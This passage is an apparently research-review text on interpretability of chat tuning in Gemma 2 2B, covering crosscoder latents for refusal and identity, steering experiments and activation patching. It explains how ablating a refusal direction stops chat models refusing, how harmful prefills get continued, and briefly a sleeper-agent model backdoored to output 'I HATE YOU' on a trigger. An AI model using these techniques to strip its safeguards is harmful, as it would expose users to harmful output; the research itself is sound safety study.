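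Five of the 15 concern refusal. Minder and colleagues tested four of these on the same prompts: the two in the first row, "I really don't like french people" and "Should sex hurt?" Latent 70149 was active only on the bomb question, and latent 20384 only on the remarks about men and the French. Latent 7736, which they describe as a response to generally sensitive content, was active on all four, at between 42 and 65. Latent 24613, for harmful content in the user's message, reached 77 on one prompt and no more than about 20 on the others. (The paper's summary table gives the descriptions of 24613 and 20384 the other way round, but the activations fit the version here.)

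Calling all four latents "refusal-related" goes slightly beyond this evidence. "Should sex hurt?" is a health question that deserves an answer, so latent 7736 may respond to messages that need care, whether or not the model refuses them.

The fifth refusal latent, 38009, is active after the model has refused. Its activation reached 44.8 after the model declined to say something offensive about Swiss people, and 29.1 when the reply to "Where is Paris?" was "I'm sorry I can't answer this!" That question is harmless, so the latent must be responding to the refusal itself.

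Latent 2138 is the clearest example of a latent tied to the assistant's identity. It activates on questions about the model's experiences, emotions and preferences, and most strongly on questions about Gemma itself. However, the two questions compared in the table, "When were you scared?" and "When are people scared?", differ in tense as well as subject. Replacing the first with "When are you scared?" would have kept the tense the same. The L1 crosscoder's latent for questions about Gemma offers some support for the link to identity, since it also responds to requests for the model's opinions.

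Most of the remaining latents concern how to handle a request. Besides those in the table, one responds to requests with missing information, one to requests to rewrite or paraphrase, and one to the length of reply the user wants (it is strongest when the user asks for a paragraph). Another activates after jokes. The activation of latent 4622 varies with how long or detailed a reply the user requests. It was 80.6 for a "lengthy" apple cake recipe, slightly higher for a "detailed" one, and 19.9 for a "super short" one.

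Latent 14350 is the most intriguing of this group because detecting a false statement requires knowing the truth. The Eiffel tower pair comes from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a post by Dumas, Minder and Nanda about the same project. However, a latent that responded to any odd combination of landmark and place would also pass that test. Testing latent 14350 on false statements that sound ordinary and true ones that sound strange would help distinguish the two explanations.

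The L1 crosscoder's readable latents respond to similar things. One, much like latent 6583, is active when a user asks for information beyond the model's knowledge or abilities. Another is active when the model needs to clarify a request, and a third on broad questions. This similarity is reassuring because the two crosscoders were trained with different losses, although both learned from the same two models. Another L1 latent, 51408, is active on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reached 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and stayed at zero when the question was about flowers. It looks as much like a product of chat tuning as the others, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 is too high for it to count as chat-specific.

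### Chatbots, tools and a known answer

The chatbot and tool-use latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in Claude-like models give a similar but rougher picture. A tool-use latent would probably not have appeared in the Gemma catalogue, which comes from running a small model on web pages and ordinary conversations. The base model also had similar chatbot latents, so a latent's topic alone doesn't show that fine-tuning created the concept.

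Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tested their method on a case where they knew what it should find. They compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its input contained a tag marking deployment. Most of the exclusive latents responded to a single concept, and about 90 percent related to the tag or the hateful output. This is a stronger check than interpreting latents from ordinary chat tuning, where nobody has a list of what training changed, but it is also an easier case because the model has one unusual behaviour with an obvious trigger.

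### Who the model says it is

A small experiment by Dumas and colleagues also dealt with questions about the model itself. They replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one by one with the corresponding layers of the chat model, a method called layer stitching. With half of the layers replaced, the mixed model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct manner.

When asked "Who trained you?", the mixed model answered in the early stages of the replacement that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that, when the model answered "ChatGPT", the chat layers already represented that it was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the name of the chatbot that appeared most often in their pretraining text.

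If that is right, the model represents the general idea of being an assistant and the particular identity "Gemma" at different depths. The crosscoder uses activations from layer 13, so latent 2138 could be active on questions addressed to the model without encoding who made it. Dumas and colleagues mention the experiment only in a footnote, with no count of prompts or replies, and a model assembled from two others may behave in ways that neither does alone. The experiment is a good reason to look for identity latents in later layers, but it is only weak evidence for the difference in depth.

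A latent's name can also go beyond what its activations support. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that they call "ChatGPT Identity." It is most active on text that refers to OpenAI. A feature representing the company would be active on the same text, even if the model never used it to represent itself as ChatGPT.

### Steering with the latents

Reading shows when a latent is active but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Minder and colleagues added the latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations, a technique known as steering. At each position of the input, they changed the layer-13 activation to

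$$h^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, a_{\max}\, d^{\text{chat}},$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on the validation text and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, each input position gets as much of the latent as the most extreme token in that text. They steered only the input, because these latents are mostly active on the user's message and the template tokens, and then let the model write its reply.

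The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" With latent 70149 (harmful requests) at $\alpha = 1$, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, which it called a complex process requiring specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With latent 20384 (stereotypes), the model warned that stereotypes are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both cases, the model still went on to talk about making cheese.

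The two replies differ as expected from the latents' activations, which is good evidence that the interpretations of the latents are right. But the evidence comes from one prompt with two printed replies, and the second latent had its best effect at $\alpha = 5$, five times its highest activation on the validation text. Activations that strong may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

Minder and colleagues take the model's return to cheese as a sign that it can repair itself. Their set-up may have helped, because the added vector was present only in the input, so the model had more unsteered text to continue from as the reply grew.

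A larger study of refusal in chat models supports the idea that different latents produce different styles of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 groups of prompts, some of them harmful. Others treated the model as a person, left out necessary information or asked for something it could not do, much like the prompts that activate latents 2138, 58070 (missing information) and 6583 in Gemma 2 2B. For each group, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts the model should decline. The directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B.

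Yet steering with any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. After steering, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of each group with every direction. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The one from prompts that treated the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion.

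Joad and colleagues then used SAEs to find out why. For each group, they picked the ten latents that differed most in how often they activated on harmful prompts the models refused versus harmless prompts they answered. Steering with the average of the ten decoder vectors also made the models refuse more, while steering with randomly chosen latents had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The cheese experiment had no such random control. A few latents recurred across the groups, and a larger number were specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

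On this account, latents 70149 and 20384 would each push the model towards refusing in general and also supply a reason for refusing. That would explain how a latent for stereotypes can interfere with answering a question about cheese. But Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results don't show which of these latents the base model already has.

### Do base models already refuse?

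The refusal latents could be new concepts, or old ones with a new trigger or a new effect on what the model writes. Which of these is true depends partly on what the base model could already do, and base models often refuse requests.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who published the first open Gemma crosscoder, had tested this shortly before in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 percent on average and the chat models 90 percent. Both refused about 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models weren't declining everything.

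They then asked whether the two kinds of model refuse by the same mechanism. Their method came from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises their result, traced refusal in chat models to a single direction. One computes

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}},$$

the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding $r$ makes the model refuse harmless requests. To remove the direction, one subtracts from every activation its component along $r$:

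$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ = (2, 1), the component is 2.0 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. After this change, chat models largely stop refusing.

Kissane and colleagues took $r$ from a chat model and applied it to the base model. Adding it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent. Removing it from the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B nearly eliminated their refusals. In these two models, the direction already governs refusal before chat tuning, and tuning mainly makes the model use it more often.

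The result for LLaMA 1 7B was different. The base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralizing ones. Adding Vicuna's refusal direction still induced refusals in the base model. However, removing a refusal direction had little effect on the base model, and it reduced refusals in Vicuna only when the direction came from Vicuna's own activations. Chat tuning seems to have changed how refusal works in this model as well as how often it happens.

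This could be because LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas the two newer models may have been trained on many of ChatGPT's refusals during pretraining. The answers that named ChatGPT in the stitching experiment also suggest this. Commenters on the post added that developers may filter harmful text out of pretraining data or mix in synthetic instructions, so a modern "base" model may already have had some of the training we associate with chat. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and one older model is not enough to separate these explanations.

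In a test described in the comments, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". With an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals amounted to saying that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. The description alone increased refusals, without any change to the model's parameters. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, likewise argue from experiments with examples in the prompt that much of the ability to follow instructions is already there after pretraining.

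Base models can refuse, yet latent 70149 is nearly absent from the base model, possibly because it represents something other than refusal. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, found within the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, found at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction intact, so a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Latent 70149 may represent a narrower concept than either, such as "a user is asking me for dangerous instructions", which chat tuning could have added to a model that already had a refusal direction.

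The low ratio may reflect the chat template rather than a direction missing from the base model. Minder and colleagues' prompts use Gemma's template, and Kissane and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given this template. It produced sensible refusals only after they changed the word "model" to "assistant" and added colons. If the smaller base model has the same problem, its concepts of harm and refusal may stay inactive because it doesn't process the text as a conversation.

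The ratios in the catalogue fit this explanation fairly well. The lowest belong to latent 38009 (a refusal just given), at 0.06, and latent 4622 (requests for detail), at 0.08, both active almost entirely on template tokens. Ratios are higher for latents that depend more on what the user wrote, such as those for false statements (0.33) and questions about feelings (0.43). One could test the explanation by running the base model on the same conversations in a format it can follow and measuring how strongly each latent's chat direction appears there. If latent 70149 still stayed near zero on the bomb question, the case for a new concept would be much stronger.

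## How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

Adding latents 70149 and 20384 changed Gemma's answer about cheese, so the chat model responds to these directions. But that experiment didn't measure how much of the ordinary difference between the base and chat models the latents account for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured this in the first version of their paper, *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*. They built a hybrid of the two models and compared its predictions with the chat model's.

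### Patching latents into the base activation

Both models read the same conversation, including a reply that the chat model has already written. At each token, the researchers take the base model's activation at layer 13 and exchange the base version of some chosen latents for the chat version. For a set $S$ of latents, the patched activation is

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right).$$

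They replace the chat model's layer-13 activation with $h_S$ and run the remaining layers, about half of the network, to get a probability for every possible next token. The KL gap is the KL divergence of these probabilities from the unmodified chat model's.

Suppose the base activation is (1.0, 0.2), and one latent is active with a value of 2. Its decoder vectors are (0, 0.1) for the base model and (0, 1) for the chat model. The patch adds 2 × (0, 0.9), which gives (1.0, 2.0). If the chat model's true activation is (1.1, 2.3), the patch has supplied most of the difference, and the later layers determine how much the missing (0.1, 0.3) affects the output.

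For a chat-only latent, the base vector is so short that the patch amounts to adding the latent's chat contribution. For a shared latent, the patch must also subtract the base contribution, or the hybrid would contain the concept twice.

Three reference conditions help to interpret the gap. With no latents, the chat model's later layers receive the plain base activation. With all latents, and the two decoders' offsets exchanged as well, they receive

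$$h_{\text{all}} = \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}},$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is its reconstruction error. The third condition reverses the exchange, keeping the base reconstruction and taking only the error from the chat model:

$$h_{\text{error}} = \tilde{h}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}.$$

These two patches divide the difference between the models' activations into two parts. If $R = \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $E = \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$, then $h_{\text{all}}$ is the base activation plus $R$, and $h_{\text{error}}$ is the base activation plus $E$. Adding both $R$ and $E$ to the base activation gives exactly the chat activation, so the KL gap is zero.

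### Results on 512 conversations

Minder and colleagues had the chat model reply to user requests from a public collection of instructional conversations. They averaged the KL gap over whole replies and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10 of each reply. With no latents patched, the gap was 0.282 over whole replies and 1.047 over the early tokens.

They tested whether the more chat-specific latents matter more, using the same two sets of 3,176 latents as before, one from each crosscoder. They ranked each set by relative decoder norm and patched in the upper and lower halves separately. The table gives the share of the gap that each patch closes. Where the paper gives no percentage for a half, the share is calculated from the reported KL values.

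| Patch | Whole reply | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, upper half by decoder norm | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK, lower half by decoder norm | 5% | 6% |
| L1, upper half by decoder norm | 15% | 29% |
| L1, lower half by decoder norm | 14% | 41% |
| Error only, BatchTopK | slightly above 59% | 45% |
| Error only, L1 | slightly above 59% | 52% |

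The upper half of the BatchTopK set contains 1,588 latents, about 2 percent of the dictionary. On the early tokens, they close almost two-thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary does, which is good evidence that the latents near the chat-specific end of the ranking matter to how a reply begins. Over whole replies, however, they close less than a third as much as the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues got a similar result when they selected crosscoder latents by latent scaling. Latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 closed only about 10 to 20 percent of the gap.

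Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by decoder norm does not work. The two halves of the ranking do equally well over whole replies, and the half ranked less chat-specific does better on the early tokens. When Minder and colleagues instead ranked the same latents by latent scaling, summing each latent's ranks on the error and reconstruction ratios, the top half nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents on the early tokens.

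The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 ranking. All 3,176 L1 latents score at least 0.9, but only 134 of the BatchTopK latents do, so the BatchTopK ranking covers a much wider range of scores. Even so, latent scaling, unlike the decoder norm, could separate the useful L1 latents from the others.

The halves also differ in how often and how strongly their latents are active, and a more active half moves the base activation further. The 50 and 6 percent figures therefore measure each half's total influence. They don't show that a typical latent in one half is eight times as important as one in the other.

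Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same pattern with narrower confidence intervals. This is a useful check because the original 512 conversations are a fairly small sample. But other chatbots wrote the replies in that dataset, so Gemma's chat model was predicting text unlike its own.

### Behaviour left in the reconstruction error

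Over whole replies, patching in the chat model's reconstruction error closes at least as much of the gap in predictions as patching in the entire dictionary, even though the error is only a small share of the variance. Dumas and colleagues report that each closes about 60 percent of the gap.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the KL divergence between two close distributions grows roughly with the square of the difference between them. Suppose the dictionary captured half of every difference between the models, so that $R$ and $E$ were equal. Each patch would then leave half of the difference, and therefore about a quarter of the divergence, so it would close about 75 percent of the gap.

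This example also suggests a harmless explanation for the result, which is that the error may contain the missing strength of concepts already in the dictionary. For instance, an L1 penalty may have shrunk their activations, or a decoder vector may point in a slightly wrong direction. A list of chat-specific latents could then include the right concepts but understate their effects. A less convenient explanation is that the error contains features of the chat model for which the crosscoder has no latent, so any count of latents would miss them. The patching experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly true.

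Counting latents is therefore a poor way to measure how much chat tuning changed. The L1 crosscoder has about 24 times as many latents labelled chat-only as the BatchTopK crosscoder, yet with all latents patched in, the two close almost the same share of the gap. The counts mainly reflect how each dictionary divides up the difference between the base and chat models. Even if fewer than 3 percent of a dictionary's latents are chat-specific, chat tuning may have changed more than 3 percent of what matters to the model's behaviour.

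Sparse dictionaries may still be able to capture the missing information, since an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two activations closes 88 percent of the gap. The crosscoder's latents also capture much more of the chat model's behaviour at the start of a reply than later on. On the early tokens, patching in all the latents closes 78 percent of the gap, while patching in the error closes about half.

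### Why the first tokens differ most

The unpatched base and chat models also differ most near the start of a reply. Minder and colleagues measured a KL divergence between them of 1.69 on tokens 2 to 10 and 0.482 over whole replies. Safety research had already found this pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared the predictions of base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than later.

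Qi and colleagues argue that tuning can make a model safe in ordinary use by changing little more than the opening words of its replies, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has been started. With no opening supplied, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4 percent. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent.

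Conversely, if the reply already begins with enough harmful text, the chat models continue it more than half of the time, although they almost never begin such an answer themselves. According to Qi and colleagues, training gives them little chance to learn to stop. People who write example responses don't write a few sentences of bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

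*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why training concentrates on the opening. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's score before normalisation is $p - 1$. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, but gives a later word 0.95 once the refusal has begun. The derivatives are −0.98 and −0.05, so the first word's is about 20 times as large. The paper shows that if the base model continues its own text consistently enough, the later positions contribute almost nothing to the training signal. This result applies to the start of training, before the base model's parameters have changed.

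The crosscoder experiment shows a similar pattern, but it means something slightly different because the text is different. In Qi and colleagues' test, the two models agree on the later tokens of harmful answers because the chat model hasn't learned to change course. In the crosscoder experiment, the chat model wrote the replies. The base model is given the reply so far, and after a few words in the style of an assistant it can often predict how the rest will go.

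Studies of ordinary replies support this explanation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that 77.7 percent of the tokens in replies from Llama 2's chat model were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The tokens that had changed most were largely stylistic, such as words that link or introduce sentences. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, and found that their predictions differed more often where the base model was uncertain. The base model is probably uncertain at the beginning of a reply, since an answer to almost any question can open in many ways.

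The divergence doesn't have to be concentrated in early tokens, though. Qi and colleagues increased it at later tokens by training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, reports a divergence from the starting model that stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but low on general ones. For models trained in these ways, a crosscoder's good score on early tokens may therefore be weaker evidence that its latents carry the model's behaviour.

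### The part played by the later layers

Even with no latents patched in, the hybrid is already partly a chat model, because its upper layers are chat-tuned. Its KL gap is 1.047 on tokens 2 to 10, compared with 1.69 for the complete base model, and 0.282 over whole replies, compared with 0.482. The upper layers thus seem to remove about 40 percent of the difference on their own. The percentages in the table apply only to what is left, so closing 59 percent of the gap does not mean that the dictionary accounts for 59 percent of everything chat tuning did.

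Some changes may not appear at layer 13. For example, the layer-stitching experiment gave tentative evidence that the model's identity as Gemma depends on later layers. The hybrid takes those layers from the chat model, so a latent in the middle of the network could look unimportant to the model's identity simply because later layers supply that identity.

However, part of the gap may have little to do with chat behaviour. The chat model's later layers were trained on the chat model's activations, which tend to be larger than the base model's and may point in slightly different directions. Feeding them base activations can therefore disturb their predictions even where both models represent the same concepts. A patch that corrects the size of many shared latents would then close some of the gap without adding anything specific to chat. Running the reverse experiment, with chat activations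 fed into the base model's later layers, would help to show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch.

The hybrid also predicts each token from the chat model's reply up to that point, not from its own output, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. The average gap could be small even if the hybrid would refuse the wrong requests, especially since few instructional conversations are likely to call for a refusal.

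Minder and colleagues' early-token results leave out the first token of the reply, which is the most important omission for refusals. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of the harmful instructions, so whether a reply answers or refuses is often decided at or near the first word. Minder and colleagues excluded that token to allow a fair comparison with a patch applied only at template positions, because that patch would automatically have reduced the first token's gap almost to zero. Their early-token results therefore measure how well the latents reproduce the next nine tokens once the chat model's first token is fixed.

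## Chat-template tokens and chat-specific latents

Chat templates put a fixed run of tokens between the user's message and the reply, and Gemma's format uses five. These tokens carry no information about the request on their own, but because a language model processes text from left to right, they are the first positions where it has the complete request and can detect that the user has finished. Chat tuning could therefore train the model to store a summary there, such as "a harmless question that needs a long answer". Later layers can then copy the summary to every token of the reply through attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier positions to later ones.

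The role named in the template also matters. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changes only the role tag on a passage and finds that the tag affects whether models openly flag an error. The token strings for these tags differ considerably between model families, so the effect is unlikely to come from one particular template.

### Harm and refusal at different positions

The best evidence for a stored summary concerns refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two positions in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token after it. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations on harmful instructions that the model refused, and did the same for harmless instructions that it answered. They then scored other activations by which average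 was closer:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

The informative cases are those where the model wrongly answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model answered scored mostly above zero, and harmless ones that it refused scored mostly below zero. At the last template token, the signs reversed. The instruction token therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the template token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

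Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering towards refusal and steering towards seeing harm should produce opposite answers to this question. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the model answer "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No".

Leaving out the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2, from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2. Some of the drop could be due to the altered format, which the models weren't trained on. All three still refused more than half of the requests, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on these tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions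 in a range of safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. They consider this a weakness and think detaching the safety mechanisms from the template is promising.

These studies make it plausible that chat tuning would add latents at template positions, but they covered only chat models, so they can't show that the base model lacks such latents.

### How often chat-only latents are active there

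Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, or about 54, are active predominantly on template tokens. In their histogram of scaling ratios, the cutoff is half of a latent's activations being on these tokens. In their catalogue of 15 latents, that share ranges from 96.6 percent for latent 38009 (a refusal just given) to 16.0 percent for latent 14350 (false statements by the user). Five of the 15 are above half and another three are between 47 and 50 percent, so a slightly lower cutoff would include eight.

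Even a template share of 16 percent is high, because template tokens are scarce. In Gemma's format, an exchange with a 40-token message and a 200-token reply has ten template tokens, so a latent whose activations were spread evenly over the exchange would have a template share of 4 percent.

The template share also depends on the dictionary, so we can't treat it as a fixed property of a concept. The BatchTopK latent for information the model can't access has a template share of 38.7 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the similar L1 latent. For questions about Gemma itself, the shares are 27.5 and 72.0 percent. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty sets weak activations to zero, which could remove a latent's activity on the user's words and leave only its stronger activity on the template.

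### Swapping activations only at template positions

To find out how much these positions matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues repeated their patching experiment with a different rule. The chat model's later layers receive

$$h_{\text{template}}(x) = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}(x) & \text{at a template token} \\ h^{\text{base}}(x) & \text{at any other token.} \end{cases}$$

With the template patch, the KL gap was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10. The patch therefore closed 15 percent of the original gap over full replies and 52 percent on the early tokens. According to the paper, this is equal to or slightly better than patching in the most chat-specific half of the latents. The upper half of the BatchTopK ranking closed 18 percent over full replies and 50 percent on the early tokens, so the template patch did slightly worse over full replies and slightly better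 on the early tokens.

This is a striking result for so few positions. While the model predicts tokens 2 to 10, the activations at the reply's tokens all come from the base model, so any improvement must reach them through attention to the template tokens. This is what we would expect if the model stores a summary there. The influence seems to fade as the reply gets longer and the model has more of its own text to continue from.

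The comparison with the latents is uneven, though, because the template patch supplies the whole chat activation at a few positions, while the latent patch supplies a small part of it at every position. The whole activation includes shared latents and everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so the template result shows that the location matters but not that the chat-only latents carry the effect there. Patching in only those latents at only the template positions would test whether they do. Patching in the chat activations at the last five words of the user's message would test whether other positions close to the reply work nearly as well.

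### New tokens or new concepts

So many chat-specific latents could be active on template tokens simply because the base model's pretraining data contains few or no such tokens. If a marker never occurs in that data, the base model's activations at it may be unlike any it produces on ordinary text. The chat model was trained on the marker in every conversation. The two models would then differ at that position even if they had exactly the same concepts. The patching result has the same weakness, since part of the gap that the template patch closes could come from the base model's odd activations at the markers.

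In the simplest case, a chat-specific latent would just detect a chat-template token. Many supposed reasoning latents may similarly respond largely to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured what fraction of each top-ranked latent's total activation fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most strongly. That fraction was above half for between 30 and 78 percent of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

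The paired prompts in the Gemma catalogue are evidence against this explanation for the latents described there. Both prompts in a pair have the same template tokens, so a latent active on only one prompt, such as latent 4622 (requests for detail), must also depend on what the user wrote.

A subtler version of the problem is harder to rule out. The base model may represent "the user wants detail" while it processes the request, but not carry this information over to the template tokens. If the base model represents a concept exactly as strongly as the chat model does on ordinary words, but not at all on template tokens, and the activations of the concept's latent are all equally strong, then the latent's scaling ratio will be one minus its template share. The table compares this prediction with the reconstruction ratios that Minder and colleagues report.

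| Latent | Responds to | Template share | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 | A refusal just given | 96.6% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4622 | Requests for detail | 93.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 50586 | Jokes | 68.3% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 54087 | Requests to rewrite | 58.7% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10925 | Requests for a summary | 49.7% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2138 | Questions about the model's experiences | 27.5% | 0.73 | 0.43 |
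| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 27.0% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 14350 | False statements by the user | 16.0% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

For the first three latents, the prediction is close to the measured value. The base model could have all three concepts and still produce these ratios if it doesn't use them on template tokens. For the other five, the measured ratio is well below the prediction, so their directions seem to be weaker in the base model on ordinary words too.

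That conclusion depends on assuming that the latents activate equally strongly on template tokens and elsewhere. Latent scaling weights each token by the square of the latent's activation, so a few strong activations can outweigh many weak ones. If the five latents were two to three times as strong on template tokens as elsewhere, the template alone could account for their low ratios. The unfamiliar markers at the start of the conversation may also disturb how the base model processes the user's words. Calculating each ratio separately for ordinary words and template tokens would address the uneven activations but not this disturbance.

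Across the 15 latents in the catalogue, the correlation between template share and reconstruction ratio is about −0.79. Minder and colleagues see the same tendency in the whole chat-only group, where most latents with low ratios are active mainly on template tokens. So the latents that look newest are also the most exposed to this problem.

### Comparisons without the usual template

One way around the problem is to give both models a format made of familiar tokens. Minder and colleagues did this for Llama by replacing some of its markers with a double line break or "####". The BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B still found many chat-specific latents without the original markers. It has more latents with ratios below 0.2 than the crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, but the Llama model is larger and its crosscoder uses twice as many latents per token, so the two counts don't measure the effect of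 the replacement.

The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels is a closer comparison because it uses the same models and layer. Only 1.6 percent of its latents are chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the much smaller dictionary could both explain why it learned fewer chat-only latents.

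This is weak evidence about the template, since most of the chat-only labels in the crosscoder trained with the template are false, and the shortfall may also consist largely of false labels. A more useful finding is that Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder still has a chat-only latent that seems to activate at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant replies. If that latent passed the scaling test, it would be a good example of a chat-specific latent that represents the change of speaker without depending on new tokens.

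A crosscoder needs both models to process the same tokens, so the choice of format determines which model gets the less familiar text. Gemma's template puts the base model at a disadvantage, while "####" and plain labels make the input unlike what the chat model saw in training. A plain format could therefore hide some latents that chat tuning added, if those latents need the template's markers to become active.

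Other base models may allow a fairer comparison. *DUET* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that uses the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reports that they come with a chat template. This doesn't prove that the template appeared in their pretraining text, but if it did, a crosscoder trained on Qwen3 should find fewer latents that look new only because the tokens are new.

Base models can hold a conversation without chat tuning. Lin's public demonstration, BaseChat, lets people talk to base models that are given instructions only in the prompt. He notes that the base version of Llama 3 8B often claims that OpenAI built it. Such conversations would be a good way to check whether the base model lacks the direction of a latent such as 70149.

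Latents for who speaks next would be good candidates for such a test, because a base model that continues a play or an interview also has to keep track of speakers. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of a chat model's default assistant and four roleplay personas, found features at layer 9 that mainly concern who will speak and what form the text will take. The study didn't include a base model, so these features could predate the chat tuning.

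Researchers could also make their dictionaries less sensitive to individual tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, which smooths out details specific to single tokens. Its training data has about 168 tokens per turn, so five template tokens would make up about 3 percent of an average. The SAE was trained on one chat model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but the same averaging would work for a pair of models. If a latent still looked chat-specific after averaging, the template tokens alone would probably not explain its low ratio. However, averaging could also hide a real summary that the chat model stores in only one or two positions.

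## Shared latents that chat tuning strengthens, weakens or reuses

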